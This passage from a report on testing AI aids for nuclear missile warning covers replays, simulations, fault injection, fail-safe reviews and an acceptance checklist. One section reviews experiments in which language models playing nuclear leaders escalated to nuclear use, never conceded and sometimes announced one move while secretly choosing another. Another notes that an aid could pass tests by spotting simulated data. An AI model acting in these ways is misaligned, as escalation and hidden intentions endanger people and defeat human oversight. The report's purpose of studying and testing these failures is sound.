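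Cazares also points out that a false-alarm percentage makes sense only when a system receives separate items to classify. A satellite monitors continuously, so nobody can count the times it correctly raised no alarm. For the satellite stage, testers should report false alarms per year.

### Substitutes for a real attack

Replaying past false alarms is the easiest substitute for testing an aid in a real attack. An obvious first case is the Soviet alarm of 1983, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls the most famous near-accident involving automation. In the first few minutes of the replay, a good aid would abstain instead of confirming or dismissing the attack.

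Only about ten false alarms have good public records. An aid that passed replays of all ten could still fail on up to 26 percent of similar cases, and its developers will have read the same histories and designed it to pass. Testers should therefore reject an aid that fails a replay, but treat a pass as only weak evidence that it is reliable. They can make the replays harder by changing details, such as giving every command post the same false numbers in the June 1980 case. They should also mix in simulated attacks that resemble the false alarms, so that an aid cannot pass by dismissing every warning.

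**Test launches and space launches** provide real plumes and radar tracks, and testers know what was launched. They can measure how often the aid detects a launch, how long it takes and how accurately it predicts the path. At six to 20 missiles a shift, crews would collect 300 launches in 15 to 50 shifts. But most of those would be familiar types, so testers should report results for each type separately. If a new missile has flown only five times and the aid detected every flight, its miss rate for that missile could still be as high as 45 percent. Testers would also learn little from these launches about how the aid would perform in a massed attack, in which hundreds of plumes may overlap.

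Only simulations can test how the aid handles a large missile attack. They can show whether the software keeps up with hundreds of tracks, whether it mistakes a barrage for a broken sensor, and how its assessment changes as missiles arrive in waves. How well the results predict whether the aid would recognize a real attack depends on how realistic the simulations are.

Engineers can also inject faults, such as cutting a data link, delaying a radar report, sending the same message twice, stopping a clock or replacing random digits with 2s. Each fault takes seconds to create, so they can try thousands of combinations, including faults during a simulated attack. Fault injection is the most direct test of the failures that caused the alarms of 1980, although it covers only the faults that someone has thought of.

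In silent running, the aid receives live data alongside the current system, but its output goes only to a log. Engineers can then see how often it would have raised an alarm during real weather and equipment failures, and compare its output with the crew's decisions. A year of silent running is better than a much larger set of archived tracks for finding faults in clocks and data links, because an archive may not preserve those faults. Silent running cannot show how crews would react to the aid, or whether the aid would detect an attack.

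Only full exercises test the crew and the aid together. Crews should work through the same kinds of scenarios with and without the aid, in random order and with the real deadlines. If crews make the right decision 90 percent of the time alone and 95 percent with the aid, researchers need about 430 scenarios in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At four scenarios a shift, the total of 860 would take more than 200 shifts. An exercise too small to show this modest improvement can still reveal a disastrous display.

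Simulations, injected faults and exercises all need equipment that cannot send data to live displays, as the 1979 test-data accident showed.

### How synthetic data builds in assumptions

To simulate an attack, a designer must choose how many missiles the enemy fires, from where, at what intervals and in what weather. An aid trained on the simulations learns patterns that reflect those choices. If every simulated attack has at least 50 missiles, the aid may learn to classify a salvo of five as harmless. It could then score perfectly on new attacks from the same simulator but dismiss a small strike aimed at command posts.

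Running more simulations, even a million, would make the estimated miss rate for simulated attacks more precise, but it would not show how the aid would handle real attacks unlike any in the simulator. If one real attack in ten were of that kind and the aid missed half of them, its real miss rate would be at least 5 percent, however good the test results were.

Every attack in the training data is synthetic and nearly every harmless event is real, so the model can separate the two by learning to recognize synthetic data, perhaps from noise that is slightly too regular. It would then do extremely well in tests but might miss a real attack. To check for this, engineers can use the same simulator to create harmless events, such as research rocket launches and sunlight on clouds. If the aid raises alarms for those as well, it has probably learned to detect the simulator. Engineers can also insert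 simulated plumes into real satellite recordings, so that attacks and harmless events have the same background.

The test should be built by a different team from the one that built the training simulator. Working from intelligence on foreign forces and without access to the first simulator, the second team will make different assumptions. A large drop in performance on its attacks would show that the aid depends heavily on the first team's choices. Both teams may still share assumptions common across the military, such as the belief that war would build up slowly.

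### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models learn assumptions from text instead of a simulator. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep franker discussions private. A model trained on public text could therefore expect more escalation than real leaders would choose. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and have not tested it.

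They were responding to the best-known experiment on the subject, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

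Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that the simulation's random accidents then escalated. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline.

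For the 95 percent figure, Payne seems to count every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on his scale, including two that are threats. He mentions three occasions when a player threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a weapon, so up to three of the 20 games may have involved only threats.

The rules also favored escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and in the deadline games the side with more territory won when time ran out. The deadline games also had different stories, including one in which the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A critical blog post by skyresearch, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, adds that he had no human players for comparison and did not vary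 the wording to test whether it affected the results.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the framing, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, and no model chose actual use in more than 1.9 percent. Unlike in Payne's study, each scenario was a single question and escalating earned no points, so this was not a replication. Still, the results suggest that the design of Payne's game explains much of his very high rates.

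The more useful finding for a buyer is that the answers were unstable. The five runs differed only in the order of the options, but all five agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

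Other studies also found that changing the prompt affected how much models escalated. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasized coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

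None of these experiments measures how well a model assesses a warning, so they provide no estimate of miss or false-alarm rates. In Payne's closest scenario, the models are told that they have "credible evidence" of a coming nuclear strike, so they never have to decide whether the evidence is false. Payne's models also choose among 30 actions, which an aid that only assesses warnings would not do. But a biased assessment could still push people toward escalation without recommending anything. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that models were already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

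The models' forecasts of their opponents are more relevant to an aid that judges intent. Claude's forecasts had little overall bias. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far opponents would go, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked. A model that forecasts well from past behavior can fail when that behavior changes, as it might at the start of a war. The opponents here were other models, so the error rates do not apply to governments.

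These studies also suggest tests for any warning aid that includes a language model. Testers should give it the same sensor data many times, reorder the reports, translate them, and add or remove a countdown. The aid's likelihood ratio should stay the same throughout. Replacing Russia with France in the reports may reasonably change the base rate, but if two missiles have the same plume and path, the aid should give the sensor evidence the same weight.

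### Fail-safe reviews

Testing an aid on its own can miss dangers that arise when it is used within a larger system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, proposes fail-safe reviews to find such dangers. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of how well a country's nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The article argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also recommends that reviewers look beyond launch control to intelligence analysis and other uses of AI that shape what leaders believe.

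A US federal committee initiated by Senator Sam Nunn reported on nuclear fail-safes in 1992, and in December 2021 Congress required a new independent review, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The Biden administration gave the work to RAND and MITRE, two nonprofit research organizations, as Oxford Analytica reports in *US nuclear 'fail-safe' thinking may interest Russia*. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

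Secrecy limits who can do such a review, but people other than the developer and the command buying the aid could still do it. RAND and MITRE have staff with security clearances, though both depend heavily on government contracts. Congress's auditors, who examined NORAD's computers in 1981, answer to a different branch of government. Canada, as a partner in NORAD, could supply reviewers from outside the Pentagon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends drawing on experts from industry and science as well as government. A mixed team would be best, because experts in nuclear operations often know little about AI, and vice versa.

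Reviewers should keep their own secret set of test cases. The developer would deliver the software to a secure site and receive only the scores, so it could not tune the aid to the test. The government could publish the testing method, the number of cases and whether the aid passed, while keeping the sensor data and alarm threshold secret.

Other countries would have to take the test results largely on trust. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with missiles in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is safe. Fail-safe reviews avoid this problem because each country checks its own systems. Participants at a 2024 meeting in London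 discussed how such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification (European Leadership Network, 2025). But without verification, a government can also do a poor review and announce that all is well.

In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) published a call for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures. Such a statement could give officials in each country a reason to ask for a review, though it would not prove that any testing had taken place.

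### An acceptance checklist

A government should set its requirements for an aid before it sees the test results, or it may be tempted to lower them for an aid it has already paid for.

| Item | What the developer must show | Reason to reject the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms for each type of event, with the number of cases and a 95% upper bound | One overall accuracy figure, or simulated and real cases mixed together |
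| Calibration | How often its stated probabilities prove right for real launches, in good and poor conditions | Confidence stays high as accuracy falls |
| Abstention rate | How often it abstains on real launches, simulated attacks and harmless events, and why | A low error rate that depends on abstaining from most simulated attacks |
| Crew performance | Decisions by crews with and without the aid, against the same clock | No improvement, or later first reports |
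| Sensor failures | Its output when each source is missing, late, duplicated or corrupted | It treats a broken sensor's silence as evidence |
| Change control | A fixed version, with a full record of every change and retest | The developer can alter the software without approval |
| Switching off | Written conditions, a named officer and a practiced fallback | Crews cannot meet their deadlines without it |

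The calibration report should mark the probability of a nuclear attack as untested.

Change control matters so much because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. If the developer retrains the model every six months, no version will accumulate more than six months of silent running. Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the old and new versions on the same archive. If the two disagree on 40 events out of a million, analysts can examine all 40. The crew should keep the old version ready to restore. A new sensor or data format also counts as a change, even if the aid's code stays the same.

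A language model available only through a company's online service would fail this item because the company can change or retire it, so the government needs its own fixed copy. Payne expected that newer versions, which might behave differently, would soon replace his three models.

The conditions for switching the aid off should include evidence that its tested error rates were wrong. Suppose the developer promised one false alarm in 18 years. If that rate were correct, the chance of two in a given year would be less than one in 600, so two within a year should be enough to suspend the aid until engineers find the cause. Other conditions could include an assessment that contradicts the sensors' counts, a failed daily test or an unapproved change. During an alert, the duty officer should be able to mark the aid itself as not trusted, like any other source. Crews need regular shifts without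 the aid, because an officer who doubts they can manage without it will hesitate to switch it off.
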